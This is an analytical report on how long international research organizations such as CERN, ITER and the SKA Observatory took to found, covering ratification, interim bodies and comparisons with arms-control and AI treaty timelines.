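The procedure did not make construction start earlier either, since Sweden and Denmark had already started building through their own company. The ERIC gave the other countries votes and direct responsibility for the money, but ESS would probably have had much the same buildings in 2015 without it.

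The saving also depended on earlier work by European governments, which adopted the ERIC regulation in June 2009, a month after choosing Lund. If they had agreed on a site in 2003, they would have needed a treaty, a national company or some other legal form, because the ERIC did not exist yet.

SKAO's founders would have had difficulty setting it up as an ERIC. An ERIC must have its seat in an EU state or an associated country, and those countries together must hold most of the votes. Australia, China, India and South Africa would have had to accept a permanent European majority in an observatory whose telescopes all stand outside Europe. The United States would have to accept the same condition in an AI project founded as an ERIC.

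An ERIC can also admit a new member more simply. The United Kingdom joined ESS on 10 June 2016 and Spain on 26 April 2018, each one day after a council vote. Both governments had already decided to join, but neither had to deposit an instrument of ratification and wait for a notice period.

The statutes offered founders' terms for twelve months, and the United Kingdom joined within that time. Spain missed the deadline, after which new members had to make a special contribution towards capital already spent. Spain may have hesitated because it had lost the bid to host the facility to Lund, although Hungary had also lost and joined at the start.

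### Seven founders and seven latecomers

SKAO began in January 2021 with five members. Portugal joined on 25 February and China on 26 June, so all seven original signatories were then members. Seven more countries have joined since. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the treaty documents they deposited.

| State | Deposit | Member from |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 20 December 2021 | 19 January 2022 |
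| Canada | 15 March 2024 | 14 April 2024 |
| India | 4 June 2024 | 4 July 2024 |
| Spain | 29 July 2024 | 28 August 2024 |
| Germany | 2 October 2024 | 1 November 2024 |
| Sweden | 9 July 2025 | 8 August 2025 |
| France | 5 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 |

The time between signing and ratification is a poor measure of a government's speed if the government can choose when to sign. India ratified 68 days after signing, compared with 21 months for Britain, but it did not sign until March 2024, five years after the ceremony in Rome, and evidently completed most of its approvals first. Sweden also waited, signing in January 2025 and ratifying less than six months later.

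Spain applied the convention provisionally from 30 June 2023, which let it participate 13 months before it deposited its instrument.

France took the longest to join of the countries that had announced a firm intention to do so. President Emmanuel Macron declared on 28 May 2021 that France would join. *SKA Observatory to welcome France as new member* (Cavallaro, 2021) described France as the first country beyond the seven founders to do so, but six others joined before it did. France signed an accession agreement in 2022, as SKAO reported, but still had to take the convention through its national procedures. Macron signed the accession documents in March 2026, the government deposited the instrument on 5 May, and France became the fourteenth member on 4 June.

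The founding of CERN, ESO and EMBL had to wait for France. SKAO's drafters made nothing depend on French ratification, so five years of French procedure delayed only France's own membership. Before France joined, French researchers took part through a cooperation agreement from March 2022, and the French computing company Bull won a construction contract in 2025.

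## Which stage took the most time?

Getting from the first proposal to a signed agreement took most of the time. For the five organizations based on a treaty, this stage took from about three times as long as ratification (CERN) to more than twenty times as long (ITER). The table gives the four dates for all six organizations, with the years since the first proposal in brackets.

| Organization | First proposal | Signature | Legal entity | First operation |
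|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 9 December 1949 | 1 July 1953 (3.6) | 29 September 1954 (4.8) | 1957 (7 to 8) |
| ESO | 21 June 1953 | 5 October 1962 (9.3) | 17 January 1964 (10.6) | 1966 (about 13) |
| EMBL | December 1962 | 10 May 1973 (10.4) | 4 July 1974 (11.5) | 1974 (11 to 12) |
| ITER | November 1985 | 21 November 2006 (21.0) | 24 October 2007 (21.9) | planned for 2034 (48 to 49) |
| ESS | early 1990s | none | 31 August 2015 (over 20) | planned for early 2027 (over 30) |
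| SKAO | 1991 | 12 March 2019 (27 to 28) | 15 January 2021 (29 to 30) | in June 2026, expected within months (about 35) |

ESS has no signature date because it has no founding treaty. Using the date of its February 2011 memorandum instead would make it look as if ESS spent four and a half years on ratification.

ESS also has the vaguest starting date. *Time to establish a legal entity* (Bossi, 2025), a set of slides for the planners of a proposed gravitational-wave observatory, begins its history of ESS with a council formed in 1993. ESS became a legal entity about 22 years after that.

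### How much of the delay was ratification?

Subtracting each date from the next gives the length of each stage.

| Organization | Proposal to signature (years) | Signature to legal entity (months) | Legal entity to first operation (years) | Ratification's share of the time to legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 3.6 | 15 | 2 to 3 | 26% |
| ESO | 9.3 | 15 | 2 to 3 | 12% |
| EMBL | 10.4 | 14 | under 1 | 10% |
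| ITER | 21.0 | 11 | 26 to 27 (planned) | 4% |
| ESS | no treaty | no treaty | about 11.5 (planned) | no treaty |
| SKAO | 27 to 28 | 22 | 5 to 6 (expected) | 6% |

If all seven of ITER's members had ratified on the day they signed, its founding would still have taken 21 years.

Ratification also explains almost none of the difference in how long the organizations took to found. SKAO took about 25 years longer than CERN to become a legal entity, and slower ratification accounts for only seven months of that. ITER took 17 years longer than CERN, although its members ratified four months faster.

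The starting dates are uncertain, but changing them does not affect the result much. The latest defensible starts are December 1950 for CERN, January 1954 for ESO, April 1967 for EMBL, October 1986 for ITER and September 1993 for SKAO. With these dates, ratification's share rises to 33% at CERN and 16% at EMBL, and changes by about one percentage point or less at the other three.

The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), an X-ray laboratory in Grenoble, France, also took longer to agree on than to build. It was proposed in 1975, according to ESFRI (2009), the forum in which European governments plan shared research facilities. France and Germany agreed on the site in October 1984. *Continuity and Change in the Politics of European Scientific Collaboration* (Hallonsten, 2012) reports that eleven countries signed the convention in December 1988, about 13 years after the proposal.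 Construction started the next month and took less than six years.

ITER is the only one of the six that will spend longer on construction than on its founding.

The OECD lists a "very long birthing process" as the drawback of organizations founded by treaty, with CERN, ESO, ITER and SKA among its examples. That description fits CERN poorly. It is accurate for ESO, ITER and SKA, but ratification, the formal step that sets a treaty apart, took only one or two years for each of them. A treaty may also slow the earlier talks, as the OECD notes that the legal forms best suited to international partners often need longer preparation and negotiation.

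European officials have argued that a better legal form would help. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), which made the case for the ERIC regulation, named the lack of a suitable legal form as a major difficulty in founding research facilities, and also mentioned scarce money and technical and organizational complexity. The Commission's *Third Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2023) credits the regulation with minimizing negotiation between governments, and counts 26 ERICs.

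However, most of these ERICs run networks of facilities in several countries. ESFRI found that governments rarely argue over the sites in such networks, because each one costs little. The popularity of ERICs is therefore only weak evidence that a new legal form would speed up the founding of a single expensive laboratory.

### What if the clock starts with the talks?

SKAO took about 30 years to found, and the first 24 were spent on preparation. According to Bossi, the partners made their first memorandum of agreement in 2000, formed a company in 2011 and chose the sites in 2012. Governments began to negotiate the treaty in the autumn of 2015, and counting from then, the founding took 5.3 years.

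We can restart the clock for the other organizations too, although the starting events correspond only roughly.

| Organization | Start of government talks | Years to legal entity | Ratification's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Conference of delegates, December 1951 | 2.8 | 45% |
| ESO | New draft for governments to sign, July 1960 | 3.5 | 36% |
| EMBL | Working groups on an agreement, 1971 | about 3 | about 40% |
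| ITER | Formal negotiations, November 2001 | 5.9 | 16% |
| ESS | Memorandum, February 2011 | 4.6 | no treaty |
| SKAO | Treaty talks, autumn 2015 | 5.3 | 35% |

On this count, all six organizations took between about three and six years. CERN is still the fastest, with ESO and EMBL close behind. Ratification also makes up a much larger share of the time, over a third for every organization except ITER.

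Three to six years is the better guide for governments that have already decided to negotiate, but it is probably too short for those that have only just heard of the idea. ESO's treaty talks were short partly because astronomers had spent the previous seven years trying to persuade ministries to pay. EMBL's supporters had also settled whether biology needed a laboratory before the talks began. Governments that opened talks without this groundwork would have to do it during the negotiations.

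### Why did the years before signature vary so much?

Six cases are too few to separate the possible causes, especially since expensive projects also tend to have difficult designs. But each of the usual explanations has at least one counterexample.

**Number of members.** ESFRI warns that delays become more likely as more countries join the negotiations over a site. SKAO fits the idea that more members slow the process, because nine governments from four continents needed three and a half years to write its treaty. But CERN had twelve founders, the most of the six organizations, and was the fastest. ESO had the fewest, five, and took more than twice as long as CERN.

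Which governments take part may matter more. Russia joined the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Hamburg, in October 2007 with a promise of €250 million. Hallonsten reports that the partners then had to rewrite the voting rules. The new rules required 77% of the shares for important decisions, and Russia held 23.1%, so the other partners could not make those decisions without it.

ITER is the clearest case of cost causing delay, because its redesign took three years. But CERN was founded in less than half the time ESO took, even though CERN's planners expected to spend about six times as much as ESO's astronomers did (roughly $30 million at the exchange rate of the time, against $5 million).

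A project's effect on existing budgets may matter more than its price. Hallonsten writes that CERN's founders meant it to complement national programmes, and that it did not threaten national science budgets in its first decade. ESS met more resistance from researchers. One of Hallonsten's interviewees said many feared that governments paying for ESS would spend less on their national facilities or on the existing research reactor in Grenoble. The OECD found that many funders think they are reaching the limit of what they can spend on very large facilities, so a new proposal would probably meet more resistance of this kind than CERN did.

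**Site rivalry.** The stand-off between France and Japan delayed ITER by up to 18 months. ESFRI says the whole siting process took 15 years, but its own chronology shows less than five and a half, from January 2000, when the partners agreed on the site requirements, to June 2005, when they chose Cadarache. The 15 years probably include years of design work. Rivalry cannot explain ESO's delay, because ESO's convention left the exact site open.

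Technical reviews did little to end these disputes. Experts found all four candidate sites for ITER and all three for ESS suitable, so politicians had to choose among them.

CERN's members also argued bitterly in the 1960s over where to build a proposed second laboratory for a much larger accelerator. Hallonsten writes that nearly every member proposed a site, and that West Germany and Britain each threatened to leave CERN if the laboratory went elsewhere. An attempt to choose on scientific grounds failed. In 1970 the members agreed to build at the existing site in Geneva. Most of these governments had taken under five months to choose Geneva in 1952, and having a working convention did not make the later choice easier.

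Removing the rivalry over the site can discourage countries from joining. Germany had fixed Hamburg as the site of the European XFEL from the start, and a member of the project told Hallonsten that this made it far harder to attract partners, because no other country had a chance to host it. Apart from Germany and Russia, no member took more than 4% of the shares. ESFRI also thought that the competition between Lund, Bilbao and Debrecen to host ESS had helped to interest politicians in it.

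An unfinished design plausibly delayed ITER, whose engineers spent 8.6 years on the two planned design stages before treaty talks began. But ESS waited six years for a site after engineers had finished its design, and CERN's founders began to sign their convention before they had a final design.

SKAO is hard to classify because its engineers and diplomats worked at the same time, and dividing the years between them would require guessing which group was waiting for the other. According to Bossi's chronology, engineers formed international design groups in 2013 and governments opened treaty talks in 2015. The partners endorsed the construction proposal in 2019, the year they signed the convention.

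**A lack of political urgency** fits more cases than any other explanation. It helps explain why governments in the 1950s backed CERN more readily than ESO. ESS stalled after Germany's science council ranked it below other projects and the government dropped it.

ESO's whole founding took 10.6 years, most of them in the 1950s, and Britain had largely withdrawn by 1960. These dates do not support Hallonsten's alternative political explanation, that strains between Britain and France in the 1960s delayed ESO by eleven years.

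ITER suggests that political urgency isn't enough to found an organization quickly. The leaders of two superpowers launched it, and it still took almost 22 years. ESFRI concluded that every project it studied needed support at a very high political level to settle its site. But ESFRI also thought that the early involvement of senior politicians had complicated the choice of a site for ESS, because national prestige was then at stake.

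Urgency is also hard to measure. If we infer it from how quickly governments acted, we can't also use it to explain their speed. An early offer of money is better evidence, because governments make it before anyone knows how long the founding will take. Rival bids had held up the ESRF for about four years when France and Germany together offered to pay 68% of its construction cost and invited others to join. ESS recovered once Sweden and Denmark were willing to host it and pay almost half. But CERN's founders succeeded without such an offer, and Britain, one of the two largest contributors, hesitated until a few months before the signing.

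## How much work was done before the founding agreements took effect?

When CERN's convention took effect in September 1954, 120 people were already working for the laboratory and builders had been digging on its site for four months. ITER, the European Spallation Source (ESS) and the SKA Observatory (SKAO) also had staff at work before they became legal entities. CERN's founders used a small interim treaty, ITER's founders applied the main treaty provisionally, and the founders of ESS and SKAO used national companies.

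ESO and EMBL had no comparable body. ESO's astronomers relied on their own committee, and EMBL's planners worked through EMBO and EMBC.

### CERN's provisional Council

The interim agreement of February 1952 limited the provisional Council to planning a laboratory, investigating equipment, doing theoretical research and drafting a convention (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement constituting a Council of Representatives of European States*, 1952). The Council had legal personality in its members' territory, and states that had signed but not yet ratified the agreement could take a full part in its work.

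West Germany pledged $35,000, Italy $25,000 and Norway at most $5,000. Denmark offered the use of Niels Bohr's institute instead of cash. With a gift from Britain, which was only an observer, the Council started with about 1 million Swiss francs, according to Kowarski.

The Council set up four groups: one for each of the two accelerators, one for the site and administration, and one for theory. The senior staff worked part-time and lived in seven different countries. By March 1953 the Council had about 70 staff.

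The Council went beyond planning in July 1953, after governments had begun to sign the convention. Although its legal role was still to supervise a loose set of design groups across Europe, it opened a temporary laboratory in Geneva, gave an architect design contracts and prepared the site. The proton synchrotron team moved to Geneva that October, into the university's physics institute and some huts beside it. Young engineers left secure jobs at home, relying on what Kowarski calls a "moral commitment" because the organization that would employ them did not exist yet.

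Major excavation began on 17 May 1954, when only three of the twelve states had ratified. In Amsterdam, the synchrocyclotron group wrote a complete specification and collected competing bids, so that the permanent organization could sign contracts without delay.

This work cost 3.7 million Swiss francs between May 1952 and September 1954, less than 3% of what the planners expected to spend on the laboratory over seven years. The spending after July 1953 was a gamble, though the sum was small and Britain, one of the two largest contributors, ratified before the digging started. Kowarski admitted that this money would have been wasted if ratification had failed, but thought the people in charge would not have called it a gamble.

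The interim agreement ran for eighteen months, until November 1953, but the convention took effect almost eleven months after that. Members could prolong the agreement only through a supplementary agreement that also provided more money. The Council asked for further contributions in July 1953 and at every later session.

The agreement also expired automatically on the day the convention took effect, so Amaldi, the Secretary-General, was the sole owner of CERN's assets for eight days. During that time he was responsible for the 120 staff and about 2,500 square metres of premises. According to CERN, the new Council took over the assets and liabilities at its first meeting. The drafters could have avoided the gap by keeping the old Council in office until the new one met.

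### How does provisional application work?

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way, such as in a separate document. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

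Governments like provisional application because they can often agree to it without waiting for parliament. Some constitutions restrict it for the same reason. If parliament must approve any treaty that requires public spending or changes the law, a government that applies the treaty first is acting without that approval. Parliament may then find it hard to reject an organization that already has staff and buildings. Colombia attached a reservation when it ratified the Vienna Convention in 1985, because its constitution did not recognize provisional application and left the approval of treaties to Congress.

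Spain joined SKAO through provisional application in June 2023, 13 months before it ratified the convention. SKAO's council can admit a new member by unanimous vote on whatever terms it chooses, and the FCDO records that Spain's terms included provisional application. The convention was already in force for other states, so the arrangement let Spain join early but did not affect the founding date.

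### ITER's eleven months

ITER's negotiators arranged for a whole founding agreement to apply provisionally. On 21 November 2006 the seven parties signed a separate arrangement of six short articles, which appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). They undertook to follow the main agreement, as far as their domestic laws allowed, until it entered into force. The condition about domestic laws avoided most constitutional objections but made it hard to know exactly how much each party had promised. Any party could leave on 120 days' notice.

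An interim council met after the signing to activate the organization. According to *Iter Joint Implementation Agreement for $10 Billion Fusion* (2006), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in Paris, Japan's parliament still had to ratify the agreement. By September 2007, Japan had ratified it and only China had yet to finish, Ikeda reported in *News from the ITER Organization* (2007). Even well-informed diplomats can be wrong about which government will be slowest, so an interim body needs enough money and time to continue past the date when the agreement is expected to take effect.

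The interim organization had 115 staff at the start of 2007 and 170 by 10 September. Some of the initial 115 had moved from the design offices in Germany and Japan that closed at the end of 2006. The ITER Organization's *2007 Annual Report* gives its spending commitments for the year as about €46 million, including the two months after the agreement entered into force.

By then contractors had cleared forest and put up a fence, and archaeologists had surveyed the site. The organization had finished its ten-month design review and was preparing its safety files for the French nuclear regulator. It applied for a construction permit on 28 September, less than four weeks before it became a legal entity. A school for its staff's children had opened that month with 104 pupils.

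The interim council met again in July, in Tokyo. *Second Interim ITER Council held in Tokyo* (Griffith, 2007) reports that the council gave instructions on staffing and cost estimates for construction, and on proposed agreements with the French authorities. Member governments were therefore already supervising the project much as they would after ratification.

### Two national companies

A company is quicker to set up than an interim treaty because no parliament has to ratify it. SKAO's partners used a private, non-profit British company called the SKA Organisation, which operated for just over nine years before SKAO became a legal entity. SKAO's *History of the SKA project* dates the company to November 2011, while ESCAPE, a European research project, gives December. Companies House, the British company registrar, lists a director appointed on 14 December 2011 in its *Company Overview for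 SKA ORGANISATION*. The partners may have agreed on the company in November and registered it in December.

The company's members were funding bodies and government departments. It began with 11 staff and three tasks: to finish choosing the sites, design the telescopes and set up a lasting system of governance. The members chose the sites within months. Hundreds of engineers around the world then worked on the design, which passed its final overall review in December 2019. The company also wrote the construction proposal and a plan for setting up the observatory.

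The company's members were considering how to replace it less than two years after they founded it. SKAO's *The makings of an international science organisation* describes an October 2013 committee report that recommended a treaty organization because the telescopes would operate for more than 50 years and belong to many countries. SKAO also wanted to move equipment, money and people across borders more easily.

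The handover was complicated. Theunis Kotze, SKAO's in-house lawyer, said "there was no book to refer to" on moving staff and assets from a private company to an international organization. *From SKA to SKAO* (2021) dates the transfer of all staff and assets to 1 May 2021, three and a half months after SKAO became a legal entity. ESS had made a similar transfer in 2015, though it became an ERIC and not a treaty organization, and its company completed the handover in one month.

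That Swedish company, ESS AB, started building the main facility in 2014, a step the SKA Organisation never took. Its owners, Sweden and Denmark, could decide this without waiting for the other nine founders. If those nine had not joined, the two hosts would have had an unfinished neutron source and more than half its cost still to fund. A national company can therefore start early if its owners are willing to take that risk.

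### What could interim bodies not do?

None of the four interim bodies could commit all the future members to the full cost of construction. CERN's provisional Council had to ask for more money every few months. ITER's commitments for 2007 came to less than 1% of its estimated construction cost of €5 billion. SKAO lists securing its funding commitments among the achievements of 2021, after it had taken over from the interim company. Sweden and Denmark could pay for early construction at ESS but could not commit other countries to contribute.

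Interim bodies also usually lack the *privileges and immunities* of an international organization, such as exemption from tax and protection from lawsuits. CERN's members promised the provisional Council only the privileges their existing laws allowed. The SKA Organisation and ESS AB were companies under national law. According to SKAO's *Our legal status*, the observatory has its privileges in Britain because it is an international organization.

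ITER is an exception. The European Commission gave the interim organization and its staff the same privileges and immunities throughout the EU that they would have after ratification, including those on tax and immigration. EU ministers had approved the underlying agreement two months earlier. The decision did not apply in the other six parties' territory, but ITER's site was in France, so its staff most needed protection in the EU. The decision also provided that the permanent organization would inherit all the rights and obligations of the interim one, so ITER avoided a repeat of Amaldi's eight days.

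The largest contracts generally had to wait until the founding agreement took effect. CERN's synchrocyclotron group had bids ready but left the signing to the permanent organization. ITER signed its first agreement for the supply of components, with Japan, on 28 November 2007, according to Fusion for Energy's *ITER Organization and Japan sign first Procurement Arrangement* (2007). This was five weeks after ITER became a legal entity. However, the interim organization could already legally make contracts in the EU, and its design review had ended only in September. ITER might not have been ready to order components much earlier even if every party had ratified at once.

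SKAO's contracts depended more clearly on the treaty. In *The SKA-lowdown with Ant*, published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, an official explained that SKAO could start accepting members' funds and preparing purchases now that it was a legal body. SKAO's *SKA construction steams ahead with over two dozen contracts committed* describes long preparations with industry, but purchasing began only after the council approved construction in June 2021. Over the next nine months, SKAO awarded 35 major contracts worth almost €134 million, mainly for software.

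Waiting for ratification may have delayed SKAO by several months. In 2019 its staff aimed to hold the first council meeting in June 2020, but the council first met in February 2021. The company spent part of that time completing reviews of the construction plan, so the telescopes were probably delayed by less than eight months.

Interim bodies are most useful while the work is cheap. CERN's physicists could spend two years on designs and tests before they needed to buy an accelerator. An AI project that had to buy large amounts of computing power at the start would need its members' money much sooner.

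### How much time did they save?

A reasonable measure of the head start is how much later the facility would have opened if the permanent organization had done the interim body's work itself. This delay can't be longer than the time the interim body spent working. It may be shorter, because a new body starts slowly and some of the interim body's work might have been done later without delaying the opening.

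| Project | Interim body | Time at work before the legal entity | Estimated head start | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Provisional Council | 29 months | 1 to 2.4 years | Fairly firm |
| ITER | Interim organization | 11 months | Under 1 year | Firm upper limit, uncertain effect |
| ESS | ESS AB | 8 to 20 months of construction | About 1 year, more if design counts | Rough |
| SKAO | SKA Organisation | Just over 9 years | 4 to 8 years | Weak |

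The CERN estimate is the best supported. Its upper figure covers the whole life of the provisional Council, and the lower covers only the period from October 1953, when the proton synchrotron team was together in Geneva. Kowarski, who had directed one of the four groups, claimed a head start of "several years' concrete work", which is a slight overstatement.

At ITER, the interim organization probably let site work start most of a year earlier. But the start of research has since slipped from about 2016 to 2034, so the earlier start has had no visible effect on when scientists can use the reactor. This estimate leaves out the design teams that had worked since 1988, without which governments might not have founded ITER.

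The same doubt applies to the SKA Organisation. It worked for eight years up to the final design review, but only about four of those came after treaty talks opened in 2015. Four is the safer figure, because governments would hardly have negotiated a treaty for a telescope that had no site. The engineers might also have finished sooner if the treaty had been ready earlier.

The figure for ESS is a range because it is unclear when in 2014 construction began. The partners had also been updating the design since 2011, which could add as much as three years.

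An interim body can start only when governments agree to pay for one. At CERN this took 2.4 years from the first proposal, half the time it took to create the permanent organization. SKAO's partners set up their company about 20 years after the first proposal, and ITER's interim organization started 21 years after the Geneva summit.

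## Do other international agreements go faster?

Once formal talks begin, other agreements do not go much faster. The five organizations founded by treaty took about three years on average from the start of government talks to signature, and nuclear arms treaties took slightly longer. The fast agreements saved most of their time before the talks, because a disaster or a powerful government got the talks started early.

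### Averaging five sets of agreements

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to forecast how long it would take the United States and China to sign an agreement on AI safety. He started from five sets of past agreements and gave more weight to those he thought more relevant.

| Set of agreements | What the clock measures | Mean (years) | Weight | Weight × mean |
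|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Agreements among several states since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
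| Those in the previous row that concerned security and came from a great power | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| Weighted mean | | | 100% | 4.54 |

The safeguards agreements contribute about two fifths of the total. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country without nuclear weapons must agree with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on how inspectors will check that it isn't building any. If we drop these agreements and rescale the other weights, the mean falls to 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

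There is a good case for leaving the safeguards agreements out of the average, because their figure measures the time to entry into force and the other four measure the time to signature. The countries involved had also already accepted the main obligation and may have felt little pressure to finish the details. But safeguards agreements are about inspection, which would also be among the hardest subjects in an agreement between the United States and China. I would use 3.3 years as the typical time to signature and treat the 9.4 years for safeguards as a warning that inspections could take longer to negotiate.

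The five sets overlap, so they contain less evidence than they seem to. SALT 1, the first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers, is in the first two sets, and the fifth set is part of the fourth. Guest found that 90% of his weighted data lay between 2.1 and 9.4 years, but he warned that the overlap makes the spread look narrower than it is.

He gives half the weight to agreements timed from the first written proposal, which is close to how the six organizations were timed. Those agreements took about three years to sign. Among the founding treaties, only CERN's came near that, at 3.6 years, and the SKA Observatory's took at least 27. Part of the gap may come from what counts as a proposal, since scientists usually propose a telescope long before anyone proposes a treaty about it. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because ESO's founders had a draft convention in November 1954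 and still took almost eight years to sign one.

### Four years from what?

Guest had in mind an agreement in which the United States and China would ban *training runs* (the large computations that produce new AI models) that were likely to create powerful systems with dangerous goals. Inspectors would check compliance, as would mechanisms built into computer chips. Members would cooperate to keep the necessary hardware away from countries outside the agreement.

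He expected the two countries to sign about four years after concern about AI surged among the public and policymakers in both, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He went below the historical average mainly because he thought frightened governments would hurry. He also thought better technology might help negotiators find compromises, and that preparing beforehand could save a little time. On the other hand, AI is somewhat harder to verify than many weapons, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. Even frightened governments might stall while they learned which safety measures worked.

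The four-year figure applies only if governments negotiate seriously and no catastrophe comes first. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, even with a surge of concern and at least ten specialists working mainly on getting the agreement. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that they would then open serious talks with China.

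Guest starts counting when concern surges, which is much later than the first public proposal, the starting point used for the six organizations. Suppose someone publicly proposes such an agreement in 2023, concern surges in 2030, and the two governments sign in 2034. Guest would count four years, but the rule used for CERN and ITER would give eleven. It is fairer to compare Guest's figure with the time each organization took from the start of government talks, because he expected talks to begin within months of the surge.

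People could also reasonably disagree about whether Guest's four years have begun. He defined the start as the point at which concern is high enough to make extreme measures possible, and in 2023 he thought neither country had reached it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (September 2026), a Hungarian news article, described a new wave of argument about whether AI could cause human extinction. Some experts in that debate call the alarm exaggerated and a distraction from harms that already exist.

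A forecast for this agreement also doesn't apply directly to a laboratory, because the two governments would have to pay for inspections but wouldn't have to choose a site or share the cost of a large machine. Guest thought they might do without a formal treaty, at least at first. He gave a 70% chance that the agreement would be fully in force, or mostly followed informally, within six months of signature, which is faster than any of the five founding treaties entered into force.

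### Five months after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, on 26 September, governments signed two conventions in response at a special session of the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna. One requires states to give early notice of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The other sets out how states ask for help after an accident and tell the agency what help they can offer.

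The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after the signing, and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Each needed only three states to consent, compared with seven for CERN's convention. A promise to report accidents is useful even among three states, so a low threshold is safe, but three states probably could not have paid for CERN.

The accident gave governments a reason to hurry. The Soviet Union, which had the most to be embarrassed about, signed both conventions. But the negotiators also had an existing agency, the IAEA, to convene them and act as depositary, and they could work from the voluntary guidelines it had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The five months therefore don't include this earlier technical work.

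The Chernobyl conventions show that a disaster can make governments write rules within months. They are much weaker evidence that a disaster could make governments share the cost of a laboratory that fast, because neither convention created an organization or required members to fund and build a facility.

### The IAEA took less than four years

The IAEA itself is a better comparison, because its founders had to create a permanent organization. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Its statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and entered into force on 29 July 1957. The agency became a legal entity 3.6 years after his proposal, over a year faster than CERN, which governments were founding at about the same time.

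Eisenhower's speech brought the most powerful government into the project on the first day, whereas CERN's supporters needed two years to bring government delegates together. American officials first worked on the statute with a small group of allies and uranium producers, and the Soviet Union joined the drafting later. Guest thought a similar order was the most likely to work for AI, with the United States and its allies agreeing informally before they approached China.

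Ratification of the IAEA's statute took nine months, less than for any of the five founding treaties. Eighteen states had to ratify, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This ensured that major nuclear powers would belong from the start, but no single government could delay the agency, as France could at ESO.

The agency could begin work with offices, without a reactor or an accelerator. For about two decades, its staff worked in a former hotel in Vienna. Eisenhower had suggested that governments donate uranium to a shared bank, and the statute allowed for one, but members made little use of it. The agency built its first laboratory after it became a legal entity.

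An AI project that mainly inspected companies or set standards could start in much the same way, but one that trained its own models could not.

### A quick AI treaty that is not yet in force

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. States that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

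The talks took about two years, from the negotiating committee's first full meeting in April 2022 to the final text in March 2024 (Hoxtell 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). Serious negotiation took only about a year of that. It started in spring 2023 because European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate from EU governments, which came in November 2022.

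The treaty took longer if we count from the first proposal. An earlier committee began studying the idea in September 2019 and recommended a binding convention in December 2020. The treaty was signed about 3.7 years after that recommendation, almost the same interval as for CERN.

The negotiators saved time by leaving out or softening the most contentious obligations. The United States would accept binding rules for public authorities, and for companies acting on their behalf, but not for the private sector in general. The Commission wanted companies covered by default. Under the final text, each state decides whether and how to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and must declare its choice. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, but the EU's negotiators had no mandate to agree, and the final text exempts it.

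Hoxtell also found that governments resisted detailed rules on research and development. Many EU states preferred a flexible agreement with many members to an ambitious one with few. Officials kept civil society organizations and companies out of the drafting group to speed up the work and prevent leaks.

Founders of a joint laboratory would find these compromises harder to copy. A government can promise to respect human rights in its own way, but the founders of a laboratory have to agree on how much each will pay. An AI laboratory also could not easily leave military uses aside.

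Ratification has gone slowly. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period before it takes effect. The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), 20 months after it signed. The EU isn't a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

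The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. According to LexBlog, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified on 24 October, it could not take effect before 1 February 2027, so ratification will take at least 29 months. The SKA Observatory's convention, the slowest of the five founding treaties at this stage, took 22 months.

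The Council of Europe notes that the signatories include every member of the G7. France, Germany and Italy are covered only because the EU signed, while Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States signed for themselves but have not ratified.

Portfolio draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to give several possible reasons for the delay. A government gets credit for supporting the treaty as soon as it signs, before the harder work of ratification. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its members will interpret it and monitor how they apply it. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial policy or national security may not want this, especially if their competitors stay out. The EU had an easier decision because its AI Act already covered most of what the treaty requires.

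These explanations are plausible, but they don't show which obstacle delayed which state. The United States also changed its policy after signing. American negotiators had relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded.

CERN's interim agreement, which also required little money, took effect within weeks. The AI convention has already taken longer than any of the five treaties that founded laboratories and telescopes, perhaps because no accelerator or telescope depended on these governments ratifying it.

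### The projects that never got a treaty

The main comparison covers six organizations that exist and omits projects that scientists proposed but governments never founded. We therefore can't use it to estimate how likely a new proposal is to succeed, and it makes the typical wait look too short.

The International Linear Collider is one of the missing projects. Physicists want to build this accelerator, about 20 kilometres long, to collide electrons with their antiparticles. An international team published a complete technical design in June 2013, and Japanese physicists chose a site in the north of the country that August. In March 2019 Japan's science ministry said it was not ready to offer to host the machine. In early 2022 an expert panel advising the ministry judged that it was too soon even to set up a preparatory laboratory, and the collider still has no founding agreement.

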